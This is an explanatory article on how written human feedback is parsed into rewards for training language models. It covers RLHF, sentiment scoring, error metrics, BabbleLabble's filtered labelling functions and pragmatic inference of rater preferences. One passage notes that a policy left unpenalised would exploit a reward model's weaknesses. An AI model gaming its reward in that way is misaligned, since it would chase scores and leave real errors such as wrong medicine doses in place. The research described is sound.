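# How reliably can AI training systems interpret written human feedback?

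## How written feedback becomes training data

Free-text feedback is a judgement of an AI system's output written in ordinary sentences. It comes from raters, who may be people a company hires to assess answers or users who comment on an answer during a conversation. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn partly from such judgements. The programs that train them do arithmetic, so a system called a parser must first convert the feedback into a structured value they can use directly, such as a label, a score or a reward. The parser may follow hand-written rules or be a language model itself.

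In a hypothetical case, a chatbot tells a parent how much fever medicine to give a child, and a nurse hired to rate the answer writes, "Not bad, and the opening is clear, but the dose is wrong." A colleague would know at once what to fix, but a training program needs the comment converted into a number, and there are several defensible ways to do that.

### How judgements train a model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions, using examples of good answers. Second, they collect human preferences on a sample of answers and use them to train a reward model, a second model that takes a question and an answer and returns a single number predicting how good people would judge the answer to be. Third,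 the model being trained, called the policy, produces new answers, the reward model scores them in place of people, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The preferences usually come as comparisons. A rater sees two answers to the same question $x$ and picks a winner $y_w$ over a loser $y_l$. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey, explain, the widely used Bradley–Terry model assumes that each answer has a hidden reward $r$ and that only the gap between the two rewards affects the choice:

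$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the answer with the higher reward a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Adding 5 to every reward changes none of these probabilities, so comparisons can show which answer is better but not whether either is good enough, such as when both give the child the wrong dose.

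The policy then learns to increase its reward, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Liu and colleagues explain that the penalty is needed because the reward model is imperfect, and without it the policy would exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of improving. A misread comment therefore does harm beyond its own entry in the data, because it shifts the reward model and the policy then learns from the shifted version.

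Comparisons and ratings are popular because they are convenient. Most people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, and the choice can be used directly in the equation above. But these formats lose detail. In *Bridging the Gap*, a survey of feedback for text generation, Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues (2023) note that reducing a complex judgement to one score can be hard and ill-defined for the rater, and that neither scores nor rankings capture exactly what is wrong with an output. Developers also discard some of the detail that raters do supply. Lambert describes early work in which raters marked their preference on an eight-point scale, from strongly favouring one answer to strongly favouring the other, and the developers then reduced each mark to a win or loss.

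Suppose the nurse also sees a second answer, with a muddled opening but the right dose, and prefers it. The record of that choice is one bit, with no information about the dose. The reward model has to infer the reason from many other comparisons, or else it will attribute the preference to something incidental, such as the second answer's length.

How much written comments matter depends on what the developers want to learn. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) includes an analysis of HelpSteer3, a dataset in which several raters gave preferences, scores and written comments on the same pairs of answers. One rater's preference alone carried most of the information needed to recover the majority's preference, and the comments added little. This is limited evidence against written feedback, because the target was also a bare preference. When the target was how strongly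 a rater preferred one answer, the comments added about 0.89 bits of information beyond the direction of the preference, but roughly none after the analysts shuffled the comments between raters.

### What a comment can turn into

Semantic parsing converts a sentence into a formal representation that a machine can execute or calculate with. *Learning Executable Semantic Parsers for Natural Language Understanding* (Liang, 2016) uses the example "What is the largest prime less than 10?" A parser turns the question into the expression max(primes ∩ (−∞, 10)), and a separate program executes the expression and returns 7. The parser can therefore interpret the question without working out the answer, and it can make mistakes of its own. Liang's toy grammar contains a faulty rule that translates "largest" as the minimum, and the parser has to learn from examples to prefer the right rule. With the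 weights in Liang's illustration, the parser gives the correct reading a probability of 0.88 and the faulty one 0.12.

The idea of translating sentences into a formal language goes back to the 1960s and early systems such as LUNAR, which answered questions about moon rocks, and SHRDLU, which moved blocks in a simulated world. Both used hand-written rules and did not extend far beyond their small domains. From the 1990s, researchers trained parsers statistically, first on sentences paired with their formal translations and later on questions paired only with answers. Now the parser is often a language model given written instructions. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), for example, describes using an extraction prompt on whole conversations to find and categorise users' feedback.

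Translation errors are harder to detect in feedback than in questions about primes. Anyone who knows the answer to Liang's question can see the error when a wrong translation produces 2 instead of 7, but a reward based on a wrong translation of the nurse's comment looks like any other reward.

A training system can convert the comment into several forms. The simplest is a label, such as "contains a factual error". An ordinal score, such as 2 out of 5, rates the answer without identifying a fault. A signed feature assigns a positive or negative value to a particular property. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) collected examples from a two-player game in which a teacher, who could see what each coloured shape was worth, typed messages to a learner who could not. Their method turned "I think Yellow is bad" into the feature "yellow" with a value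 of −16. The nurse's comment would similarly become a positive value for the clarity of the opening and a negative value for the accuracy of the dose.

A comment can also become a small program, or labelling function, that labels new examples or abstains. The nurse's remark might yield one that compares any stated dose with a reference table, marks the answer wrong if they differ, and abstains if the answer contains no dose. One comment could then label thousands of answers, and a misreading would affect all of them. Finally, the parser can assign a reward to each step of an output, such as +1 to the opening sentence, −1 to the sentence with the dose, and 0 to the rest.

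### One comment, several readings

The crudest way to score the nurse's comment is to add up fixed weights for its words. VADER, a widely used tool, uses a list of such weights to compute a sentiment score, a number for how positive or negative a text is. Suppose the list gives "bad" −2.5, "clear" +1.6 and "wrong" −2.1. The total, $s$, is −3.0, and VADER's formula for scaling totals to between −1 and 1, $s/\sqrt{s^2+15}$, turns it into −0.61. According to the GDELT Project's *VADER Sentiment Lexicon Now Available in GCAM*, the project's news-analysis service adopted VADER's word list but left out its rules for word order.

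*Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, by Hutto, Klein and colleagues, multiplies the next weighted word after a "not" by −0.74, so "not bad" becomes +1.85. It also halves everything before a "but" and multiplies everything after it by 1.5. Under these rules, the nurse's comment scores 0.925 + 0.8 − 3.15 = −1.425, or −0.35 after squeezing. The cruder count is harsher, which might suit a medical answer, but only because it treats "not bad" as a complaint. Neither version accounts for the subject of the comment, so "Not bad, and the dose is clear, but the opening is wrong" gets the same score.

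A single overall rating has a different weakness, which is that honest readers could turn the same comment into different ratings. Lambert gives a sample five-point scale on which 3 means acceptable but nothing special, 2 means partially correct but confusing or incomplete, and 1 means incorrect or unhelpful. "Not bad" suggests a 3. A clear opening with a wrong dose is partially correct, which suggests a 2. But a parent who follows the answer will give a child the wrong amount of medicine, which suggests a 1.

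Reading feedback part by part produces separate scores. In an invented example, the answer as a whole might get +0.3, the opening +0.5 and the dose −1.

| Reading | Value | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Word counting | −0.61 | That "not bad" is mild praise, and which part is wrong |
| Word list with rules for "not" and "but" | −0.35 | Which part is wrong |
| One overall rating, 1 to 5 | 1, 2 or 3 | What pulled the rating down |
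| Part by part | Whole +0.3, opening +0.5, dose −1 | How much each part should count |

### Where error enters

Converting the nurse's sentence into any of these values requires six decisions, and all of them are built into the parser even when its designers never wrote them down.

1. Is the text a judgement at all? The nurse's job is to judge, so here the answer is easy. A user who replies "And for a toddler?" may be dissatisfied or may simply have another question. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, give the example "I'm not sure, maybe try again?", which fits neither praise nor criticism.

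2. What is its target, the part of the output or behaviour that it is about? "The dose" names its target. "Not bad" does not, and could refer to the whole answer or just its tone. Sumers and colleagues treat a remark like "Good job" as being about whatever the learner has just done, so the parser needs a record of the behaviour as well as the words.

3. Is the direction positive or negative? Plain word counting fails here on the nurse's first two words.

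4. How strong is it? Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues (2024), in *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives*, asked 78 people to place phrases such as "not bad" on a scale running from one adjective to its opposite. Negation moved people's readings towards the opposite but never all the way, and the readings varied more than those of plain phrases. A second group of 55 gave the same result. A fixed multiplier like VADER's allows for the softening and ignores the variation. It can also produce odd equivalences: in VADER's *Python Code Example*, "At least it isn't a horrible book" scores 0.43 and "The book was good" scores 0.44. As for the nurse, "wrong" might mean off by a tenth or by a factor of ten.

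5. Does it hold for everyone, or only for this rater? A wrong dose is wrong whoever reads the answer. A clear opening may partly be a matter of the nurse's taste. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* gave this decision to a language model, which had to judge whether pieces of simulated feedback were useful for any user or merely subjective.

6. How do the parts combine? The plain average of +0.3, +0.5 and −1 is −0.07, close to neutral. If the dose counts ten times as much as each of the others, the result is −0.77. If any dangerous error sinks the whole answer, it is −1. The nurse's words do not choose between these rules, so whoever designs the parser does. Information disappears at this point too: Luo and colleagues observe that a critique calling a response redundant but correct and one calling it compact but full of typos may both end up as 0.8.

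Small error rates add up across these six decisions. If a parser gets each one right 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets all six right for about 74% of comments.

### Random and systematic error, and how to measure them

Random errors are misreadings unrelated to who wrote the comment or what it concerns, as when a parser occasionally misses a "but". Systematic errors skew the interpretation in one direction for certain raters, topics or kinds of output. For example, if some raters use "not bad" as high praise and a parser reads it as lukewarm, it will consistently underrate the answers those raters liked. Whether random errors cancel out over a large dataset is disputed, but there is no reason to expect systematic errors to do so.

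To measure a parser's errors, researchers have people label a sample of comments and compare their labels with the parser's. Suppose people read 100 messages that users wrote after a model's answer and find a judgement in 40 of them. The parser flags 30 messages, 24 of them correctly. Precision is the share of the parser's flags that are right, 24 out of 30, or 0.80. Recall is the share of the real judgements that the parser finds, 24 out of 40, or 0.60. Researchers often report the harmonic mean of the two, called F1, which is 0.69 here.

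A method for detecting feedback in chats can be precise and still miss much of the feedback. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports that 84% of what an earlier method flagged was feedback (its precision), but that it found only 45% of the feedback present (its recall). The paper's own method had 100% precision and 69% recall on the same test, and 61% precision and 36% recall on a second test set with denser labelling.

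Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two labellers, corrected for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. In the sample of 100, the parser and people agree that 24 are judgements and 54 are not, so $p_o$ is 0.78. By chance, they would agree on a judgement 0.30 × 0.40 = 12% of the time and on a non-judgement 0.70 × 0.60 = 42% of the time, so $p_e$ is 0.54 and kappa is 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level.

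Correcting for chance agreement lowers the score most when nearly every label is the same. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), two groups of people rated the quality of medical conversations. On one measure, 97.05% of their scores were identical, yet kappa was −0.01. Almost every conversation got the top score, and two groups that each gave the top score to a random 98.5% of conversations would also match about 97% of the time. The high raw agreement is therefore no evidence that the raters could spot a bad conversation, though the low kappa doesn't prove that they were careless.

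Precision, recall and kappa for the whole sample don't separate random from systematic error. Suppose 20 of the 40 judgements in the sample came from blunt users and 20 from users who hedge. The parser missed 16 in all. If it missed 8 from each group, its recall is 0.60 for both. If it missed 1 from the blunt users and 15 from the hedgers, its recall is 0.95 for blunt users and 0.25 for hedgers, and a policy trained on the result will learn mostly from blunt users. All three figures are the same in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires a record of who wrote each comment.

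## The case for a rough parser with filters

Precision, recall and kappa measure only the parser. Training uses only the data that passes any later checks, so a parser that misreads most sentences can still produce good data if those checks remove the misreadings. On this view, developers can use a crude parser and put their effort into the checks.

The main evidence comes from *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations* (Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues, 2018), which describes BabbleLabble, a system that predates today's language models. Its raters answered yes-or-no questions about sentences rather than judging chatbot answers. In the Spouse task, they judged whether a news sentence suggested that two named people were married; in the Disease task, whether a sentence from a medical abstract suggested that a chemical caused a disease; and in the Protein task, whether a kinase,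 a type of enzyme, acted on a protein. They explained each answer in one sentence. BabbleLabble turned the explanations into labelling functions, ran these on thousands of unlabelled sentences, and used the results to train a classifier, a program that answers the same question about new sentences.

### From one explanation to several programs

One sentence in the Spouse task mentions "Tom Brady and his wife Gisele Bündchen". The rater labels the pair as married and explains: "True, because the words 'his wife' are right before person 2."

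BabbleLabble's parser reads this with a grammar of about 200 rule templates. Some rules turn words into symbols, and others combine symbols into larger ones until the whole explanation is a function. The parser can skip words it has no rule for, so a typo doesn't necessarily stop it. It is untrained and returns every reading the grammar allows, without selecting the best one. For 30 explanations in the Spouse task, it returned 156 candidate functions.

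"Right before" is ambiguous under this grammar. "Right" can mean "immediately", which gives a function that checks whether "his wife" appears directly to the left of the second name. It can also mean "to the right", which gives a function that checks whether "his wife" appears somewhere after the second name. A person would never consider the second reading, but the parser outputs both.

### What the filters remove

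The semantic filter runs each candidate function on the sentence that the rater was explaining and discards the function unless it returns the rater's label. In Hancock and colleagues' illustration, the first function finds "his wife" just to the left of "Gisele Bündchen" and returns "married". The second looks for the phrase to the right of her name, doesn't find it, and abstains, so the filter discards that function.

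Some wrong readings pass this test. Another sentence names the hockey player Kane twice, and the rater marked it as not showing a marriage because person 1 and person 2 were identical. One candidate function checks only that both names appear in the sentence. This is true of every sentence in the dataset, so the function returns the rater's label here but also labels every other pair as unmarried. Pragmatic filters remove functions that, like this one, give every example the same label. They also remove functions whose labels duplicate or closely track those of another. If several functions from one explanation pass the filters, BabbleLabble keeps only the one that labels the fewest examples, so that no explanation counts more than once.

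The correct reading of "right before" passes all of these tests, but a wrong one rarely does, because it has to fit the rater's example by coincidence without also fitting every other example.

| | Spouse | Disease | Protein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates from 30 explanations | 156 | 102 | 122 |
| Share correct before filtering | 10% | 23% | 14% |
| Functions left after filtering | 19 | 28 | 20 |
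| Share correct after filtering | 84% | 89% | 85% |

In the Spouse task, these percentages correspond to about 16 correct functions both before and after filtering. The filters removed nearly all the incorrect functions and almost none of the correct ones.

However, some explanations were lost. BabbleLabble keeps at most one function per explanation, so at least 11 of the 30 Spouse explanations and 10 of the 30 Protein explanations contributed nothing. Explanations that failed to produce a correct function nearly always used a phrasing that the grammar didn't cover. For example, one rater wrote "the order of appearance is X, Y" instead of "X comes before Y", the form the grammar covered.

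### Combining functions that disagree

The surviving functions often give the same sentence different labels. A majority vote would give reliable and poor functions equal weight, so BabbleLabble estimates how accurate each function is before combining their labels. It has no correct labels for these sentences, so it bases its estimates on how often the functions agree.

Suppose functions A and B agree on 82% of the sentences that they both label, and each agrees with C on only 58%. If their errors are independent and all three do better than chance, only one set of accuracies fits these figures: 90% for A, 90% for B and 60% for C. The aggregator then gives each function a weight based on its accuracy $a_j$. In simplified form, the probability that a pair is married is

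$$P(\text{married}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_j w_j \lambda_j\Big), \qquad w_j = \ln\frac{a_j}{1-a_j}$$

where $\lambda_j$ is +1 if function $j$ returns "married", −1 if it returns "not married" and 0 if it abstains. If a function with 90% accuracy returns "married" and two with 60% accuracy return "not married", the sum is 2.20 − 0.41 − 0.41 = 1.38, and the probability of a marriage is 80%. A majority vote would have gone the other way.

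The weak point of aggregation is its assumption that errors are independent. If two functions make the same mistake, they agree, and the aggregator counts their agreement as evidence of accuracy. *Language Models in the Loop* (2022) warns that programmatic rules may have more systematic biases and correlations than human annotators, and recommends modelling the dependencies between the rules. Aggregation therefore protects better against random errors than against systematic ones.

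The classifier learns from the resulting probabilities and can pick up cues that no rater mentioned. In the Disease task, it gave high weight to the words "could produce a" between the chemical and the disease, though none of those words appeared in the explanations. Across the three tasks, it scored 4.3 points higher on average than the aggregated functions did when Hancock and colleagues applied them directly to the test sentences.

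### How little a perfect parser would add

Hancock and colleagues tested how much the misreadings mattered by writing out the correct function for each explanation by hand, which simulated a perfect parser. They then compared the classifiers' F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| F1 | Spouse | Disease | Protein | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough parser, no filters | 15.7 | 39.8 | 38.2 | 31.2 |
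| Rough parser with filters | 50.1 | 42.3 | 47.3 | 46.6 |
| Perfect parser | 49.8 | 43.2 | 47.4 | 46.8 |

Most of the average gain from filtering comes from the Spouse task. In the Disease task, the filters added only 2.5 points. But better parsing would hardly help in any of the three tasks, since the perfect parser never added more than 0.9 points.

The explanations also replaced many plain labels. In the Spouse task, BabbleLabble scored 50.1 with 30 explanations, while a classifier trained on 3,000 labels scored 41.8, so each explanation was worth more than 100 labels on average. In the Disease task, 30 explanations did slightly better than 1,000 labels, and in the Protein task slightly better than 150.

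These ratios somewhat overstate the method's advantage. Writing an explanation took about twice as long as giving a label, so the saving in working time is about half as large. The researchers also used between 773 and 2,796 labelled examples per task to choose training settings, both for BabbleLabble and for the classifiers they compared it with, so the system relied on more than its 30 inputs. Plain labels gave better results once there were 10,000 of them in the Spouse task, 3,000 in the Disease task, and only 300 in the Protein task.

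### When the wrong reading is more accurate

In one case, a misreading worked far better than the correct reading. A rater had explained a "married" label by pointing out that "husband" occurs right before person 1. The function that followed this explanation as written was right 13.6% of the time, while a misreading that looked for "husband" right before person 2 was right 66.2% of the time.

This is probably because of how English sentences introduce husbands. In "Joan Ridsdale ... her husband Gordon", the wife comes first and "husband" stands before the second name. When "husband" stands before the first name, the sentence may not name the wife at all, as in the invented example "Her husband Tom thanked Dr Lee." The rater's reason was true of one sentence but made a poor general rule, and a perfect parser would still have reproduced that rule.

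This example is weaker evidence for rough parsing than it looks, because the parser did not produce the better function. The researchers found it by changing one element of a correct function at a time and checking the results against the test set. They found a more accurate variant for 57% of the functions they tried, but a search that uses the test set to pick variants will find some that score higher by chance, so this doesn't show that ordinary misreadings help. A more relevant result is that the wrong functions that passed the filters were, on average, within 2.5 points of the accuracy of the correct ones, although the percentages above imply that there were only about nine of them across the three tasks.

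Another difference is that BabbleLabble's classifier only has to identify marriages, whereas feedback on a chatbot is supposed to change what the chatbot does. A misreading that identifies marriages well counts as a success for BabbleLabble. Suppose a chatbot's parser misreads the nurse's comment about the fever medicine as a complaint about long openings, and answers with long openings happen to contain more wrong doses. The misreading would predict the nurse's ratings quite well. But a policy trained on it would learn to shorten its openings without correcting the doses, and the correlation that made the misreading useful would disappear.

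### Explanations as features

How much misreading a system can tolerate depends on how it uses the parser's output. *Joint Concept Learning and Semantic Parsing from Natural Language Explanations* (Srivastava, Labutov and Mitchell, 2017) used explanations to sort emails into seven categories, such as meeting requests and reminders. Online workers wrote 1,030 emails and 235 statements about the categories, such as "Emails from a public domain are not office requests". The parser turned each statement into a test that an email passes or fails. The results became input features, and a classifier learned how much weight to give each one.

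This system trained the parser and the classifier together, using a handful of labelled emails and no filters. In each round, it favoured readings that were likely under the parser and that helped separate one category from the rest, then updated both the parser and the classifier to fit them. A reading that doesn't help the classifier identify the category is probably wrong. The labels therefore serve a similar purpose to BabbleLabble's semantic filter, but they adjust the probabilities of readings instead of discarding them.

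Only 30% of the resulting parses exactly matched the correct ones, and about a quarter of the statements contained ideas that the formal language could not express, such as "weird addresses". With 10 labelled emails, the classifier still reached an average F1 of 0.598 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.522 for the best alternative without the parser. Perfect parses raised this by 0.043, to 0.641. The gains tapered off as the parser improved, partly because the statements overlapped.

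Hancock and colleagues compared using explanations as features with using them as labelling functions on their three tasks. A perfect parser raised the average F1 from 37.1 to 42.3 when explanations were features, but only from 46.6 to 46.8 when they were labelling functions. The tolerance for misreading therefore came at least partly from applying filtered functions to thousands of unlabelled sentences, so it can't be assumed in a system that feeds parses straight into training.

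### Language models in place of grammars

A hand-written grammar is the most fragile part of BabbleLabble, and researchers soon began to replace it. In *Teach me how to Label*, Papanikolaou (2021) trained T5, an early language model, to translate descriptions into labelling functions written in Python. The dataset had only 193 pairs of descriptions and functions. The best version reproduced the reference function exactly in about 5% of cases. This low figure leaves out any functions that did the same thing with different code, and the study did not train classifiers with the functions.

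Later systems often left out the human explanation. Guan, Chen and Koudas (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Design Accurate Label Functions?*, gave language models individual examples and asked for a label and keywords or text patterns that supported it. The models sometimes produced a good rule from a misreading. For instance, a model could misread "will never come again" as praise and still propose the sound rule that "come again" signals a positive review.

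Guan and colleagues kept filters and tested them separately. The accuracy filter mattered most, but it needed a labelled sample to identify and remove functions that were right less than 60% of the time. Without it, accuracy on film reviews fell from 79% to 69%, and results also got worse on most of the other 11 datasets. F1 on the chemical–disease dataset rose from 22 to 39, though results there varied widely between runs. Removing the filter for redundant functions often improved results.

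Filtering is still used with newer models. In *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation*, Lam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier model-written rules as shallow and add rules that use word statistics and meaning. But they still select rules by accuracy and coverage, which they estimate with a small labelled dataset.

The same approach can judge chatbot answers. Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026), in *Codifying the Judge*, had a language model write 80 programs that score answers on criteria such as logical coherence. They used 500 pairs of answers with known winners to discard programs that did no better than chance and to weight the rest. On average, the remaining programs picked the preferred answer 78.1% of the time, compared with 85.7% for GPT-5, a strong model from 2025, with its reasoning mode on.

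Huang and colleagues also used the programs to label 20,000 pairs for training a reward model. This cost about $7, compared with an estimated $364 for labelling with GPT-4. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the programs' labels led to a score of 55.8, and GPT-4's labels led to 52.2. On a second dataset, the scores were 61.6 and 57.5. Guessing would score about 50, because the test involves picking the better of two answers, so neither source of labels produced a strong reward model. The researchers also chose the criteria for the programs themselves instead of drawing them from raters' comments, so the experiment supports the filters and the aggregator but doesn't test whether a parser can recover what a rater meant.

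### What a bare comment lacks

BabbleLabble's semantic filter works because every explanation comes with a separate label. Some feedback on chatbots also pairs a label with an explanation. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset, raters chose between two answers and justified the choice in one or two sentences. But a user who types a complaint into a chat window usually gives no rating, so the filter has nothing to check the parsed function against. The parser could infer a rating from the comment, but a single misreading would corrupt both the function and the label meant to test it.

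In *Zero-shot Learning of Classifiers from Natural Language Quantification*, Srivastava, Labutov and Mitchell (2018) did train classifiers without labelled examples. They treated words such as "usually" and "always" as statements of probability and used these to train on unlabelled data. This method suits general claims about a category, such as what spam usually contains, but the nurse's comment is about one answer.

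Even a rating may not expose the error. Suppose the nurse adds a score of 2 out of 5 to the comment on the fever medicine, and the parser swaps the targets, recording that the dose is clear and the opening is wrong. This reading also predicts a low score, so it passes the semantic filter. It passes the pragmatic filters too, because it is neither constant nor a duplicate.

The same weakness affects some current methods that generate a rubric, a written list of criteria meant to explain why raters preferred one answer to another. *CDRRM* (2026) keeps a rubric only if a language model that applies it picks the known winner. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) uses a similar test and calls it "a weak safeguard". Because the test has only two possible outcomes, an irrelevant rubric can pass by chance. If 10% of rubrics capture the real reason and always pass, and the others pass half the time, only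 18% of the rubrics kept are correct. In the Spouse task, BabbleLabble's filters raised the correct share from 10% to 84%.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured a related problem, in which a language model writes a flawed critique of two answers but still chooses the correct one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's critique was flawed in 26% of the cases where it chose correctly, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's in 34%. This was very rare in mathematics, where a wrong argument seldom leads to the right answer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, check model critiques in more detail by breaking human critiques into key points and testing whether the model's critique covers, omits or misstates them. But a language model extracts the key points, so any misreading of the human critique carries over into the check.

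The pragmatic filters need no labels, and in BabbleLabble they removed 216 candidates, while the semantic filter removed 97. However, Hancock and colleagues did not test the pragmatic filters alone, and these filters need a large set of examples to which the same question applies. In the Spouse task, the question was whether two people were married, and it applied to more than 22,000 sentences. The nurse's remark about the dose applies only to answers that contain doses. Few functions label the same answers, so the aggregator also has little agreement from which to estimate the functions' accuracy.

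The tasks differed from chatbot feedback in other ways too. Their questions could be answered largely from the text. For Spouse, the researchers treated the majority label of three workers as the truth. Whether a chatbot gave a wrong dose is a similar question, but a word search can't detect whether its response opens clearly. BabbleLabble's raters also saw a list of the concepts that the grammar supported, with sample phrasings, and the Disease explanations were translated into English from existing code. Ordinary users get no such list, though this matters less now because language models can handle phrasings that no grammar anticipated.

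Discarding comments is also risky. BabbleLabble could do without a third of its explanations because the others covered much of the same ground. But with chatbot feedback, the discarded comments may come mostly from users who hedge. Developers could recover some of these comments, and catch swapped targets, by asking users to confirm the parser's reading or rate each part of the answer separately. Users would then have to provide the structured values that written feedback was supposed to make unnecessary.

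## The case for inferring what the rater values

When BabbleLabble's filters reject every reading of an explanation, the system loses whatever the rater meant. Another approach is to treat the comment as evidence of what the rater wants, and infer which preferences would have led a person to write those words in that situation. This requires a record of what the rater was responding to and a model of how people decide what to say.

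### Finding the target

Sumers and colleagues developed this approach using their game of coloured shapes. In each of ten rounds, a learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect objects worth between −10 and 10 points. The teacher, who could see the values, then sent chat messages. An object's colour determined whether it added or subtracted points, and its shape determined how many. In one version, pink squares were worth 8 to 10 points and pink triangles 1 to 3.

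The parser splits each message at punctuation and extracts a sentiment score and a target from each piece. The sentiment score is VADER's output multiplied by 30. To find the target, the parser first sorts the comment into one of three forms:

- *Evaluative* feedback, such as "Good job", is about what the learner has just done. The target is the features of the objects it collected.
- *Imperative* feedback, such as "Top left would have been better", is about what the learner should have done. The target is the features of the objects in that corner.
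- *Descriptive* feedback, such as "I think Yellow is bad", names its target directly.

Evaluative comments appeared in 63% of rounds, descriptive ones in 34% and imperative ones in 6%. Teachers tended to start with descriptions and switch to praise as the learner improved. So the words of evaluative comments, the most common type, don't identify the features on their own.

### Turning sentiment into weights

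The next step is a regression that estimates how much the teacher values each feature. It assumes that the sentiment $\zeta$ follows a normal distribution around the average value of the targeted features:

$$\zeta \sim \mathcal{N}(f \cdot w,\ \sigma^2)$$

Here $w$ is the list of unknown weights, one per feature, and $f$ is the target, scaled so that its entries add up to 1. The noise variance $\sigma^2$ is 0.5. Before any feedback, each weight has a mean of 0 and a variance of 25, which gives it about a 95% chance of lying between −10 and 10. After one comment, the estimate for feature $i$ becomes

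$$w_i = \frac{25\, f_i\, \zeta}{25 \sum_j f_j^2 + 0.5}$$

Suppose a teacher writes "Pink squares are good", which has a sentiment of +15. Pink squares are the only target, so their weight moves to 25 × 15 / 25.5, or about 14.7. If the teacher instead writes "Good job", also scored at +15, after a run that collected pink squares and yellow circles equally, each has an $f_i$ of 0.5. Both weights then move to 187.5 / 13, or about 14.4, even if the yellow circles lost points.

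The regression tracks this ambiguity. The description reduces the variance of the pink-square weight from 25 to 0.49, while the praise reduces that of each weight only to about 13, so a later comment can still change them a lot. If the teacher then writes "Yellow circles are bad", scored at −15, the yellow-circle weight drops to −13.9. But the pink-square weight jumps to 40.7, although no object is worth more than 10, because the regression still requires the two weights to average roughly 15. It treats "Good job" as a precise measurement of the run's value, when the teacher may only have meant that the run was better than the last one.

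### What the teachers' silence implies

Sumers and colleagues first recorded 104 pairs of people playing the game. They then recruited 148 more people to each teach one of three artificial learners. The literal learner used the regression as described. The pragmatic learner added two assumptions about how people talk. The third was a small neural network that learned from the recorded games to predict the teacher's values without separate steps for sentiment and target. The scores below are percentages of the highest possible score, averaged over the ten rounds.

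| Learner | Replayed messages from the human games | Live teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 30.6 | 34.7 |
| Pragmatic | 38.2 | 42.8 |
| Neural network | 25.3 | 35.0 |
| Human | – | 44.3 |

The pragmatic learner outscored the literal one by an estimated 7.8 points (95% confidence interval: 2.7 to 12.9). It also scored nearly as well as the human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their score after each round. But some human learners ignored their teachers, which lowered the human average.

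One of the two pragmatic assumptions is that a comment with no detectable sentiment is positive, so the learner scores it at +15. Teachers often typed only "pink circles" to mean that pink circles were good. The assumption fails when a criticism contains no emotive words. If the nurse had written "The dose is for an adult", VADER would have detected nothing negative, and the learner would have scored the comment as praise for the dose.

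The other assumption is that people mention what matters. After each comment, the learner makes a second update with a sentiment of −30 for every feature the comment did not target, which gradually lowers those features' weights. In the game, a teacher who names pink squares has probably named the best objects on the screen. But people correcting someone's work often mention only the faults. If the nurse writes only "The dose is wrong", this rule also lowers the weight of the clear opening, which the nurse may have had no reason to mention.

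In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) draw a weaker conclusion from silence, that an unmentioned feature is irrelevant to the choice. In their mushroom-picking task, a person chooses between two mushrooms and names the features that decided it. If these were colour and shape, swapping the mushrooms' weights should not change the choice, so the system adds the swapped pair to the training data with the same winner. With six unmentioned features, swapping different combinations gives up to 63 extra pairs. This lets the system learn from fewer comparisons, but it also multiplies any mistake. A nurse who prefers an answer because of the dose it gives may still care about a clear opening, only less, and the system would generate dozens of examples in which the opening makes no difference.

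The neural network had a different weakness. It misread descriptions with negative sentiment, which were rare in its training data, though it could interpret praise, criticism of the last run and typical descriptions. This error is systematic because it affects one kind of comment, and it would be serious in a chatbot, where a negative description might be "The dose is wrong". Sumers and colleagues suggest that more data would help. The network had only 388 rounds to learn from, although they expanded this set by swapping the colours and shapes in both the messages and the rewards.

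### Modelling the choice of words

The pragmatic learner's assumptions are fixed rules with hand-tuned numbers. A more general method is to calculate how likely a person with given preferences would be to choose particular words. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, illustrate the idea with someone who announces, "I ate some of the cookies." Listeners conclude that some cookies are left, because a person who had eaten them all would probably have said "all". If $u$ is what the person said and $w$ is what they value, Bayes' rule gives

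$$P(w \mid u) \propto P(u \mid w)\, P(w)$$

The difficult part is $P(u \mid w)$, the model of the speaker. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) apply this to a customer who asks a booking agent for "the JetBlue flight", which is also expensive. The choice of flight fits a customer who likes JetBlue and one who likes expensive flights equally well. But suppose, using invented numbers, that the first would use those words 80% of the time and the second 30% of the time. If both were equally likely beforehand, the probability that this customer likes JetBlue rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or 73%.

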